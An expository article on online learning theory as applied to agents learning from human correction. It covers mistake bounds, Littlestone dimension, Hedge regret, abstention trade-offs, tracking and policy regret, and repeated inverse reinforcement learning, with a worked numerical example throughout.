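# Mistake bounds and regret as guarantees for learning from human oversight

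## The setting: a learner, an overseer and a count of errors

Online learning theory is the part of machine learning theory that studies programs that learn while in use, with no separate training period. The program meets one situation after another, acts in each, finds out what the right action was, and adjusts. The ideas come from 1950s work on repeated games and sequential decisions, and computer scientists gave them their present form in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A typical result is a guarantee, proved in advance, that limits how many errors the program can make or how far it can fall short of some reference rule.

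Human correction fits this pattern well. A system acts, a person supplies the right action, and the system changes its behaviour. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis of an agent with a human mentor on this base. The theory is simplest when the overseer reviews every decision immediately and correctly. Real corrections are often sparse, late, noisy or wrong, and some errors cannot be undone. Each of these departures weakens the guarantees, and the ideal case is the baseline for measuring by how much.

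### The protocol

Each decision runs through the same four steps:

1. A situation arrives.
2. The learner chooses an action.
3. The overseer reveals the right action.
4. The learner updates whatever it uses to choose actions.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, described this setting for two possible actions, where being told "wrong" reveals the right answer. There is no assumption about which situations come or in what order, so an adversary may choose them to make the learner do as badly as possible. This is the main difference from ordinary statistics, in which the data come from a fixed random source. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard book on the subject, allow the source to be deterministic, random or responsive to the learner's behaviour. That caution seems right for a deployed system, since the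 people who send it requests change their habits and some will probe it for weak spots.

Any guarantee requires some assumption about how the right action is determined. If it were decided by a new coin flip every time, no learner could do better than guess, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. So the theory starts from a *policy class*, a set of candidate policies that each map every situation to an action. N is the size of the class when it is finite. In the *realizable* case, some policy in the class agrees with the overseer every time, though the learner does not know which one. In the *agnostic* case, there may be no such policy.

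In the realizable case, it may be possible to prove a *mistake bound*, a cap on the total number of errors over any sequence of situations, however long. In the agnostic case no such cap exists, because the overseer's answers may contradict every policy in the class again and again. The theory instead bounds *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of a reference policy, the *comparator*. Unless stated otherwise, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and the comparator is the policy in the class that, in hindsight, has the fewest errors on the situations the learner actually met. The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions T, so that the average regret per decision goes to zero.

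One warning about vocabulary: much of this literature uses "expert" for a candidate policy, and not for the human who gives the corrections.

### The running example

In this setting, an agent decides whether to carry out each request it receives or refer it to a person. It will make T = 100,000 decisions, and its designers have given it N = 1,024 candidate rules. An error is any decision that differs from the overseer's answer, in either direction.

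The two basic guarantees below hold for any 1,024 rules. As an example, suppose each request has a risk score, a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Rule j is to carry out every request with a score below j and refer the rest. The rules then range from carrying out only requests with score 0 (rule 1) to carrying out every request (rule 1,024).

### Halving

With perfect correction and one perfect rule among the 1,024, a very simple method called the Halving algorithm does well. It keeps a list of the rules that have matched every answer so far. For each new request, it takes the action that most rules on the list would take, or either action if there is a tie. Once the overseer has answered, it deletes every rule that would have been wrong.

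Its mistake bound follows from how quickly the list shrinks. The learner takes the majority action, so when it errs, at least half of the rules on the list were also wrong, and it removes them. After m errors, at most N/2^m rules remain. The learner never removes the perfect rule, so at least one rule always remains. Hence 1 ≤ N/2^m, which rearranges to m ≤ log₂ N.

For 1,024 rules that is at most 10 errors. The bound doesn't depend on T, so it is the same for a hundred million decisions as for a hundred thousand. Doubling the number of rules adds only one error to the bound, and a million rules would allow at most 19.

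Halving requires a lot of computation because it has to evaluate every surviving rule. Suppose that the right rule is "refer if any of three warning signs is present", and that there are 1,000 possible signs. About 166 million such rules exist. Halving would make at most 27 errors, but it would have to work through that whole list. Littlestone's paper introduced Winnow, an algorithm that stores just one weight per sign. When Winnow misses a case it should have referred, it doubles the weights of the signs present, and after a false alarm it sets them to zero. It makes at most 61 errors on this class of rules. Researchers in this field often accept a somewhat weaker guarantee to make the computation feasible.

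### Littlestone dimension

The number of rules is a crude measure of how hard a class is to learn. Suppose a class has 1,024 rules, and each refers requests with one particular score, different for each rule, and carries out all others. Halving makes at most one error on this class, because the first error eliminates every rule but one. The running example has the same number of thresholds, but they are much harder to learn.

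Littlestone found the quantity that separates the two. Picture a tree with a situation at every branching point and one branch for each of the two answers. The tree is a complete *mistake tree* of depth k if every path from top to bottom takes k answers and at least one rule in the class gives all the answers along that path. Here is one of depth 2, for four threshold rules:

```
                      score 2
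              refer /         \ carry out
               score 1         score 3
        refer /    \ carry out    refer /    \ carry out
         rule 1     rule 2         rule 3     rule 4
```

An adversary can use the tree to force errors. It presents a request with score 2 and declares the learner's answer wrong, whichever it is. It then follows the branch for the answer the learner did not give and does the same with the next score. The learner has now made two errors in two decisions, and one of the four rules still fits all the overseer's feedback, so the realizability assumption holds. The *Littlestone dimension* d of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree. By this argument, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d errors.

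A matching algorithm works like Halving, but it compares the Littlestone dimensions of the two sides instead of counting their rules, and takes the action backed by the side with the larger dimension. If both sides had dimension d, one could join their trees under the current situation and get a tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible. So at least one side has a smaller dimension. An error leaves the learner with the side it rejected, so each error lowers the dimension by at least one. The learner therefore makes at most d errors, which is the best possible mistake bound. Halving can do worse. Littlestone gives a class of nine functions on which it may err three times when two errors would suffice.

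For the 1,024 thresholds, a tree that starts at score 512 and keeps splitting the remaining rules in half has depth 10. So d = 10, and no deterministic learner can improve on Halving's bound. Randomizing helps a little, but *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, shows that a learner that flips coins must still expect at least d/2 errors in the worst case, which is 5 here. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the exact worst-case expected number of errors for the best randomized learner, using a randomized version of d.

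Now let the risk score be any real number between 0 and 1, with a threshold anywhere in that range. Even this simple class of rules has infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary presents the score 0.5, declares the agent's answer wrong, and moves to the midpoint of whichever half must now contain the true threshold. It can repeat this forever, because the remaining interval always has a midpoint and always contains a threshold that fits every correction so far. The agent could therefore be wrong on all 100,000 decisions even though some rule in the class would have made no mistakes.

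The construction works only if the adversary can place scores with unlimited precision. If scores are rounded to a fixed number of digits, the bound is finite again and fairly small. Another option is to let the adversary choose only a distribution of situations that is not too concentrated, instead of the exact situation. Sublinear regret then requires only a weaker condition, which is that the class has finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and for thresholds it is 1. Without some restriction of this kind, a simple rule does not guarantee a bounded number of errors.

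### When the errors come

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone noted at the outset that a learner could start by seeing the same situation any number of times and only later meet others that it does not yet know how to handle.

In the running example, suppose the first 99,990 requests all have score 0. The agent would carry these out under every rule, so it makes no errors, but it also learns nothing because no rule is removed from the list. The last ten requests are chosen from the mistake tree, and the agent gets all ten wrong. Its total number of errors is still within the bound of 10.

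A mistake bound therefore does not guarantee that the system will make its errors early, under close supervision, and then be reliable. A clean record is evidence of reliability only if past situations were informative about future ones. If situations come independently from a fixed random source, standard methods can turn a mistake-bounded learner into one that is probably accurate after a training phase. Anyone who relies on this extra assumption should state it.

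### Hedge

Realizability is a strong assumption when the overseer is human. A list of 1,024 rules is unlikely to include one that matches a person's judgement 100,000 times in a row, and Halving deletes even the best rule the first time that rule disagrees with the overseer.

The obvious fix is to reduce a rule's weight after an error instead of deleting the rule. Suppose the learner halves the weight of each rule that errs and takes the action whose supporting rules have the greater total weight. If the best rule makes B errors, the learner makes at most (B + log₂ N)/0.415 errors, by an argument much like the one for Halving. For B = 1,000, the bound is 2,433 errors, nearly two and a half times as many as the best rule makes.

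Tuning the weights can bring that factor down towards 2, but no deterministic learner can get below 2 in general. Suppose the class has only two rules, "always carry out" and "always refer". An adversary who knows the learner's program can make it wrong on all 100,000 requests, while one of the two rules is wrong at most 50,000 times. A learner can get below 2 by randomizing, provided the right answer does not depend on its current coin flip. That condition seems mild when the overseer judges each request on its merits, but it is harder to assume when the overseer sees the agent's choice first.

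Hedge is the standard randomized method. Freund and Schapire named it and gave it its general form in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997), building on Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. Every rule starts with weight 1. For each request, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. After the overseer answers, the learner multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. For losses between 0 and 1, it multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss).

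The analysis tracks the total weight W, which starts at N. Let M be the learner's expected number of errors.

- The best rule ends with weight e^(−ηB), so W ends no lower than that.
- If a share p of the weight sits on wrong rules in some round, the learner errs with probability p, and W shrinks by the factor 1 − p + p·e^(−η). An inequality due to Hoeffding shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). Over all T rounds, W therefore ends no higher than N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8).

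Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to drop bad rules. A large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to single errors. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the sum of the two terms and keeps the regret to at most √((T/2) ln N).

In the running example η is about 0.024, so each error reduces a rule's weight by about 2.3%. The two terms in the bound are 294 each, so the regret is at most about 589, or 0.6% of all decisions. With a hundred times as many decisions, the bound would be ten times as large, so the bound per decision would be a tenth of what it is here.

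The bound allows the agent up to 589 more errors, in expectation, than the best rule makes. If the best rule errs 1,000 times, the agent's expected total is at most 1,589. If the best rule errs 20,000 times, the limit is 20,589, so a regret bound ensures few errors only when its comparator, here the best rule, makes few.

It also depends on some details that are easy to lose in quotation. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi work out several variants, which in the running example give quite different numbers:

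| What the guarantee covers | Bound on regret | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors, T known in advance | √((T/2) ln N) | 589 |
| Expected errors, T not known in advance | 2√((T/2) ln N) + √((ln N)/8) | 1,178 |
| Errors in a single run, with 99% probability | √((T/2) ln N) + √((T/2) ln 100) | 1,069 |
| Expected errors, best rule known to err B = 1,000 times | √(2B ln N) + ln N | 125 |

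The last row connects the agnostic case with the realizable one. As B falls to zero, the bound falls to ln N, about 7 expected errors, and no longer depends on T. Published constants also differ. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a bound of √(2T ln N) by a simpler argument and leaves the sharper version as an exercise. For the same algorithm at its own recommended learning rate, the simpler proof gives 1,177 and the sharper one gives 589.

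### Why the square root stays

No algorithm can bring agnostic regret down to a constant, as is possible in the realizable case. If the right answers are coin flips, every learner will be wrong half the time on average, but the comparator is chosen after the answers are known, when some rule will have done better by luck.

Ben-David and colleagues turn this into a proof using the mistake tree. For the 1,024 thresholds, they split the 100,000 decisions into ten blocks of 10,000. In the first block, every request has the score at the top of the tree, and a new coin flip decides the right answer each time. The next block uses the score reached by following the branch for whichever answer came up more often, and so on down the tree. Whatever the learner does, its expected number of errors is 50,000. But some rule in the class gives the more frequent answer in all ten blocks, and in 10,000 coin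 flips the more frequent side exceeds 5,000 by at least 35 on average. Over ten blocks, that rule makes about 354 fewer errors than the learner on average. So every algorithm, randomized or not, has an expected regret of at least 354 on some sequence. The general formula is √(dT/8).

For this class, the best achievable figure lies between 354 and 589. For general classes, even the constant in Hedge's bound is essentially optimal. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no randomized method can beat √((T/2) ln N) by more than a vanishing fraction as T and N grow large. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, prove that Hedge itself suffers regret of this size in the worst case. *How to Use Expert Advice* (1995) establishes that the smallest achievable regret is on the order of the square root of the best rule's number of errors, so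 having a nearly perfect rule in the class reduces regret far more than a better update would.

Hedge cannot keep infinitely many weights, so for an infinite class Ben-David and colleagues give it a finite set of candidates. They simulate the optimal realizable algorithm once for every possible choice of at most d rounds in which it might err, and treat each simulated run as one candidate. Every rule in the class makes the same predictions as one of these candidates on the situations that arise, and there are only about T^d candidates. Regret is then at most √((d/2) T ln T). For an infinite class with d = 10 and T = 100,000, the bound is about 2,400 errors, roughly four times the figure for 1,024 rules. If d is infinite, as for thresholds on a continuous score, no algorithm has sublinear regret against an unrestricted adversary.

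## Choosing what to count and what to compare with

The guarantees so far count disagreements with the overseer. In the agnostic case, they compare the total with that of the best single rule on the requests that actually arrived. There are other options for what to count and what to compare it with, and an agent that does well under one can do very badly under another.

### Errors or admissions of ignorance

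*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed the KWIK framework, in which the learner may answer "I don't know" but may never be wrong. After each "I don't know", it sees the right answer. The guarantee limits the number of these responses. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, though the full definition tolerates a small probability of failure. Like a mistake bound, the guarantee assumes realizability.

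In the running example, admitting "I don't know" is different from deciding to refer. "Refer" is an answer that the overseer may think is wrong, whereas a learner that says "I don't know" is asking the overseer what the answer should be.

The idea came from reinforcement learning, where a learner's choices determine what data it gets. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly crosses a network without knowing the cost of each link. It starts with a route that costs 13 and fits an estimate to what it has seen. From this it estimates that another route costs 14, though the true cost is 12, so it never tries that route or gets the data that would correct the estimate. An agent that could tell which costs follow from its data would try the unfamiliar route once and learn its true cost.

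For a finite class, a KWIK learner can keep the same list of surviving rules as Halving but answer only when all of them agree. Each time it admits that it doesn't know, the correct answer removes at least one rule, so it makes at most N − 1 admissions. Here that is 1,023, while Halving makes at most log₂ N = 10 errors. No KWIK learner can improve on this for thresholds. An adversary can send a request with score 1, on which only rule 1 disagrees with the rest, and the answer "carry out" removes only rule 1. It then sends score 2, and so on up to 1,023. Halving would make at most one error on the same sequence.

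The two measures also rank classes differently. The 1,024 rules that each refer one particular score and carry out all others have a mistake bound of 1. But a KWIK learner may have to ask about 1,023 scores before it knows which rule is right, the same worst case as for the thresholds.

A KWIK learner needs no feedback on the requests it answers, so the overseer has to look at no more than 1,023 of the 100,000. Comparing worst-case bounds misses this practical advantage over halving, whose bound of 10 mistakes assumes that somebody catches every error.

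### Trading one for the other

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that permitting a few errors greatly reduces the number of questions a learner needs to ask. Suppose the designers tolerate one error. For each request, the learner counts the surviving rules on each side. If the smaller side has fewer than √N = 32 rules, it takes the majority action, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" removes at least 32 rules, so at most 32 can come before the error. The error leaves fewer than 32 rules. The learner then stops guessing and needs to say "I don't know" fewer than 32 more times, for a total of at most 64. With r permitted errors, the general bound is (r + 1)·N^(1/(r+1)) "I don't know" answers.

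Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible guarantee for each class, using a mistake tree with extra branches for abstentions. For thresholds, it has an exact formula: the smallest total of errors and admissions that a deterministic learner can guarantee is the largest t for which C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,r+1) is at most N, where C(t,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. In the running example this gives:

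| Errors permitted | Admissions, by the simple method | Best guarantee for errors plus admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

With five permitted errors, the agent can replace half of Halving's errors with questions and keep the total at 10. On these worst-case figures, ruling out the last error is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 980 times as bad as a question. That may well be true of a fatal drug interaction, but it almost certainly isn't true of a misfiled invoice.

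The promise never to err also depends heavily on realizability. Suppose the overseer's answers match some rule in the class in all but five situations. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that, even if the class contains only one rule, it may be impossible to guarantee fewer than five errors with any finite number of admissions. Any new situation could be one of the exceptions, so the learner can never safely stop asking. If the designers permit nine errors, the total of errors and admissions is again bounded, and is at most 108 for any class of 1,024 rules.

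With a threshold on a continuous score, no finite number of admissions is enough, however many errors the designers permit. Restricting the adversary makes a guarantee possible. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which ordinary requests come at random from a fixed source and an adversary inserts as many requests of its own as it likes. The learner may abstain, which counts against it only on ordinary requests, but it never finds out which requests those were. If the learner knows the source, it makes at most 40 errors in 100,000 decisions on a continuous threshold, and at most two needless abstentions in expectation.

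Thresholds remain easy if the learner does not know the source and the adversary plans its insertions in advance. A learner that abstains whenever the surviving rules disagree never errs. An ordinary request can make it abstain only if its score is closer to the true threshold than every earlier ordinary score on the same side. In 100,000 decisions, this is expected to happen fewer than 25 times. Some other classes of VC dimension 1 are much harder. For these, Blanchard and colleagues show that the best possible trade-off is on the order of T^α errors against T^(1−α) needless abstentions, for any α from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants, over 100,000 decisions α = 1/2 gives about 316 of each, and α = 1/4 gives about 18 errors and 5,600 needless abstentions.

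The figures for thresholds are remarkable because an unrestricted adversary can make the agent wrong every time. But the number of abstentions on inserted requests has no limit. Yu and Blanchard (2026), who gave weaker bounds for the same problem in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, suggest that an abstention could prompt human review in medical diagnosis or driving. If it did, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by inserting requests, and the guarantee would still hold.

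### A fixed or a moving comparator

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed rule for the whole period, which suits an overseer whose standard stays the same. Suppose instead that the overseer applies rule 300 to the first 50,000 requests and, after company policy changes, rule 700 to the rest. If scores are spread evenly, every fixed rule makes at least 19,531 errors.

Hedge has almost no regret here, but it is nearly useless after the change. By the halfway point, rule 700 has made 19,531 more errors than rule 300. Hedge weights each rule by its total errors since the start, so rule 700 takes all of the second half to catch up. During that half, the agent uses thresholds close to 300 and makes about 19,500 errors.

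*Tracking regret* is the learner's loss minus that of the best sequence of policies that changes at most c times. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced this kind of comparator, along with algorithms that can keep tracking regret low. One of them, fixed share, modifies Hedge by taking a small fixed fraction of the total weight after each update and dividing it equally among all the rules. This prevents any rule's weight from becoming negligible, so a rule that has long been wrong can regain weight quickly once it starts being right.

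A theorem in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), gives explicit constants. With the best settings for c changes, tracking regret is at most

√((T/2)·((c + 1) ln N + c ln(eT/c))),

where e is 2.718. Without changes, this is Hedge's 589. One change brings the bound to 1,148, ten changes to 2,986 and a hundred to 8,634, so it grows a little more slowly than the square root of the number of changes once there are several. In the example, the sequence "rule 300, then rule 700" makes no errors, and fixed share therefore makes at most 1,148 in expectation.

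The designers have to guess c in advance to get these figures. With 1,000 changes, the bound is about 25,000, a quarter of all decisions, and if the comparator may change at every step, the bound guarantees nothing. Low tracking regret is also not a benefit if the overseer's answers drift through fatigue, because the agent will follow them.

The comparator may have to change over time even when the human's wishes are stable. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues need an assistant with low tracking regret because the human also keeps revising their strategy. The assistant's tracking regret is one term in the bound on assistance regret, which measures the human and the machine jointly.

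### Whose history

Both forms of regret so far evaluate the comparator on the situations that the learner met. This is a fair comparison if those situations would have come up whatever the learner did, but if they depend on the learner's earlier actions, regret can leave out almost any amount of the damage those actions caused.

For an example, let the loss be the harm that follows from a decision, 0 or 1, instead of disagreement with the overseer. The first request asks the agent to give an outsider permanent control of a company's accounts. This does no immediate harm. But if the agent carries it out, the outsider turns each of the 99,999 later decisions into a loss, whichever action the agent takes. If the agent refers it, no harm ever occurs. Suppose the agent carries it out, and compare it with the policy "always refer":

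| | On the agent's history | On each one's own history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss | 99,999 | 99,999 |
| Loss of "always refer" | 99,999 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 99,999 |

The left column gives ordinary regret, which is zero because every policy does equally badly once the options are spoiled. A mistake bound would not help either, because only the first request would count as an error and the bound allows ten.

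The right column gives *policy regret*, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) defined in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed policy would have had if used from the start, given all the reactions it would have provoked. When the situations do not depend on the learner's actions, policy regret and ordinary regret are the same.

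Policy regret is the more meaningful measure for an agent whose actions have lasting effects, but in general nobody can guarantee that it will be low. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses the same construction as the example. An adversary who knows the learner's program can work out which first action is more likely and make that one ruinous. With two actions, the learner takes the ruinous one with probability at least 1/2, so its expected policy regret is at least about 50,000. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the learner takes its first action before it receives any feedback.

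Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low while performing badly. If some action always causes every option to have a loss of 1 on the next round, the learner can repeat that action forever and its regret will stay constant, because the alternatives it is compared with do just as badly.

Low policy regret also doesn't guarantee low ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a player can have the first without the second. A player who has taken the same action twice in a row earns 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If the last two actions differ, the player earns nothing, whichever action they take next. Repeating one action forever earns about 50,000 in 100,000 rounds, and no strategy does noticeably better, so policy regret is low. But ordinary regret holds the past actions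 fixed, and after those repeated actions a switch would have earned 1 in every round, so ordinary regret is about 50,000.

### When the environment forgets

Bounds on policy regret return if the effects of an action wear off. Suppose that each loss depends only on the current rule and the last m rules that the agent followed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari then adapt an ordinary algorithm by making it hold each choice for a block of b decisions and learn only from the block's average loss. Only the first m decisions of a block can still suffer from what the agent did before it. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

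b·R(T/b) + Tm/b + b.

For Hedge in the running example, with m = 1, the best block length is about 48. The resulting bound is about 6,200, more than ten times the bound of 589 for ordinary regret, and it grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

That slower learning is largely unavoidable. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that an adversary with bounded memory can force this rate even under full feedback, if losses may also drift over time. According to *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013), a fixed penalty for each change of action is enough to force it when the learner sees only the loss of the action it took.

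*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) recovers the √T rate, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors, for more predictable opponents. These opponents have bounded memory and follow a fixed rule under which their responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy. A reviewer who becomes somewhat stricter after a bad week might fit that description. A reviewer who never trusts the agent again after a single incident has unbounded memory, so the impossibility result applies.

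The remaining option is to get advice before doing anything ruinous. Plaut and colleagues reject measures that still count an agent as successful after it enters a permanently bad state ("Hell" in their example) because all its later actions are equally good. Their main guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state, and each then faces the situations its own actions lead to. The guarantee is achievable because the agent can ask the mentor before it acts and can apply what it learns to similar situations.

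### Reading a stated bound

The horizon matters as much as the comparator. A regret of 589 over 100,000 decisions could all fall within one stretch of 1,000. Fixed share can prevent this. With suitable settings, its regret is at most 86 on every stretch of up to 1,000 decisions, measured against the best rule for that stretch, by the same theorem that gives the tracking bound. The bounds for a hundred such stretches add up to about 8,600, far more than Hedge's bound for the whole period, but an operator who reviews the agent weekly may still prefer fixed share.

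Four questions settle most of what a bound is worth:

- Which errors does it count, and does it also limit the questions or abstentions that the learner can use to avoid them?
- Is the comparator one fixed policy, a sequence with a stated number of changes, or the overseer, and how well does that comparator itself perform?
- Does the comparator face the situations that the learner brought about, or those it would have brought about itself?
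- Over how many decisions does the bound hold, must the learner know that number in advance, and can the errors all come at once?

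## Bounding errors when a human shows the right answer

The guarantees so far start from a list of candidate rules for choosing between two actions. Nobody could write out such a list for a richer task, such as driving or handling someone's correspondence. It is often easier to assume that the overseer's choices follow from a *reward function*, which scores every outcome, and to let the agent infer this function from what the overseer does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

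Inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, someone driving on an empty road reveals nothing about how they weigh speed against courtesy. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) therefore let the same human and agent face a long series of tasks, and bound the number in which the agent does noticeably worse than the human would have done.

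### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

In this setting, the overseer's hidden reward function is the same in every task, but each task also has its own known reward. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parking, while the hidden reward covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. A car that optimises only the task reward may park perfectly but block in the cars next to it.

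Each task has four steps:

1. The task arrives. The agent knows how actions lead to outcomes and what the task reward is.
2. The agent proposes a policy.
3. The overseer compares it with the best policy, judged by the hidden reward and the task reward together. If it falls short by no more than a tolerance ε, the overseer accepts it.
4. Otherwise the agent has made an error, and the overseer demonstrates the best policy.

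In the running example, suppose the agent now chooses among several ways to handle each of its 100,000 requests. The overseer cares about p = 10 features of the result, such as the money spent or the private data disclosed, and gives each a hidden weight between −1 and 1. The task reward adds known weights to the same features. The value of a policy is the weighted sum of its features, which are scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The tolerance is ε = 0.1.

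### The ellipsoid algorithm

Halving keeps a list of rules and takes a vote. Here the candidates are all the points in a ten-dimensional cube, so the agent instead tracks a region and acts as if its centre were the true point. The region is always an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, because its centre is easy to compute.

Write θ for the overseer's weights, R for the task's weights and c for the centre of the ellipsoid. The agent proposes the policy that is best for c + R. Suppose this is an error, and let v be the features of the demonstrated policy minus those of the agent's policy. Two things follow:

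- By the true weights, the demonstrated policy is better by more than ε, so (θ + R)·v > ε.
- By the weights the agent used, its own policy was at least as good, so (c + R)·v ≤ 0.

Subtracting gives (θ − c)·v > ε. The true weights therefore lie on a known side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

The mistake bound comes from comparing volumes. A standard result from linear programming shows that each such step multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(p+1))). For ten features, this removes at least 4.4% of the volume. But the volume can't shrink forever. Any point that the agent discards differs from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one weight, so a small cube around θ always survives. Even if θ is at a corner of the original cube, the surviving part contains a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid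 is a ball of radius √p, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√p/ε)^p. The number of errors is therefore at most

2p(p + 1) ln(4√p/ε).

For p = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065. It does not depend on the number of decisions or on how many policies the agent can choose from. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises it only to about 1,571, while doubling the number of features to 20 raises it to about 4,357.

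The overseer gives at most 1,065 demonstrations but has to judge all 100,000 policies to know when a demonstration is needed. Amin and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no judgment is enough, and argue that a shortfall the human fails to notice should perhaps not count as an error.

### The lower bound and the gap

Some of these errors are unavoidable. To prove this, Amin and colleagues draw each hidden weight at random between −1 and 1 and use tasks that test one feature at a time. The agent can either do nothing, which has a value of 0, or take an action whose value is the weight on that feature plus a known task reward. In effect, it has to guess whether the weight is above or below a threshold.

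Each task's reward puts the threshold in the middle of the interval where the weight could still lie, so any algorithm is wrong about half the time. The human's answer roughly halves the interval, and the next task on that feature splits what remains. After about log₂(1/ε) tasks per feature, the interval is about as short as ε, and a wrong guess is too minor to count as an error. The expected number of errors is therefore at least of order p log(1/ε). In the running example, the construction forces at least 10 expected errors.

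The upper bound is of order p² log(p/ε), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of at least p. Most of that gap comes from using ellipsoids. The agent could instead keep the exact region that remains and act on its centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any cut through this point removes at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the volume of a convex region. The rest of the argument still works, and the bound falls from 1,065 errors to 80. In general, the new bound is of order p log(1/ε), which matches the lower bound. The drawback is that the region can gain a new face with every error, and its exact centre of gravity is very hard to compute in many dimensions.

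### Choosing the tasks, and showing single runs

An agent that can choose its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. Amin and colleagues construct an environment with one state for each hidden weight. In each state, the human can stay and collect that state's reward or leave for a reference state worth 0. A demonstration includes the human's choice in every state, so it shows whether each of the ten weights is above or below a threshold. The agent then moves each threshold to the middle of the remaining interval. Four demonstrations are enough to find every weight to within 0.1, and in general O(log(1/ε)) are enough to find every weight to within ε, whatever the number of features. The comparison with 1,065 is a little unfair because each of these demonstrations contains ten answers.

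Providing a complete policy is demanding for an overseer, who would more naturally show a single run. But learning from single runs is much harder when outcomes are partly random, because a good policy can have an unlucky run. Amin and colleagues therefore have the overseer check individual actions, and count an error when an action's long-run value is more than ε below the best available. The overseer then takes over in the state where the agent erred and shows one run from there, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

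One run is a noisy sample of the best policy, so the agent averages a batch of runs before making a single cut. The batch size grows as 1/ε², and the mistake bound is of order p²/ε² up to logarithmic factors, where p is now the number of states. The constants are also large. For ten states, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the inequality behind the proof requires about 360,000 errors per batch, so the guarantee is useless for an agent that makes 100,000 decisions.

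### Few errors without knowing the reward

An agent can make few errors without identifying the reward function. If every task is the same, it errs at most once, copies the demonstration from then on, and learns almost nothing about what the overseer would want in other tasks.

In the running example, suppose one feature is the amount of data permanently deleted, and no option in the first 99,000 requests deletes anything. The agent may have a perfect recent record by then, but its weight on deletion is still untested. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that observed choices can't reveal the parts of an objective that didn't affect them.

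Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every state's reward never changes behaviour, while any other difference between two reward functions changes it in some task. They also show that if no task could cause another error, the agent's estimate must be within ε of the truth on every weight. But an agent that doesn't choose its tasks cannot make this happen. The theory also assumes that the overseer acts optimally by their own reward function. If the overseer may be irrational, even more reward functions fit their behaviour.

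### Counting the small losses too

Losses below the tolerance don't count as errors, but they can add up. If the tolerance is 0.1, an agent that falls short by just under that amount on each of 100,000 tasks loses almost 10,000 in total without making an error. A regret bound includes these losses, but the known algorithms require the overseer's choice on every decision.

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to a medical resident learning by watching an attending physician. For each patient, the resident recommends a treatment and then sees which one the physician chooses, but never hears the reasons. The physician judges treatments by a weighted sum of features that is hidden from the resident. The loss is how much lower the resident's recommendation scores on that sum than the physician's choice.

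Their algorithm estimates the weights and recommends the best option under that estimate. After a correction, it moves the estimate towards the features that the physician's choice had more of, taking shorter steps in directions it has already explored. Earlier methods made this shortening permanent, which required cautious updates. The new algorithm undoes the shortening once the estimate has moved far enough away.

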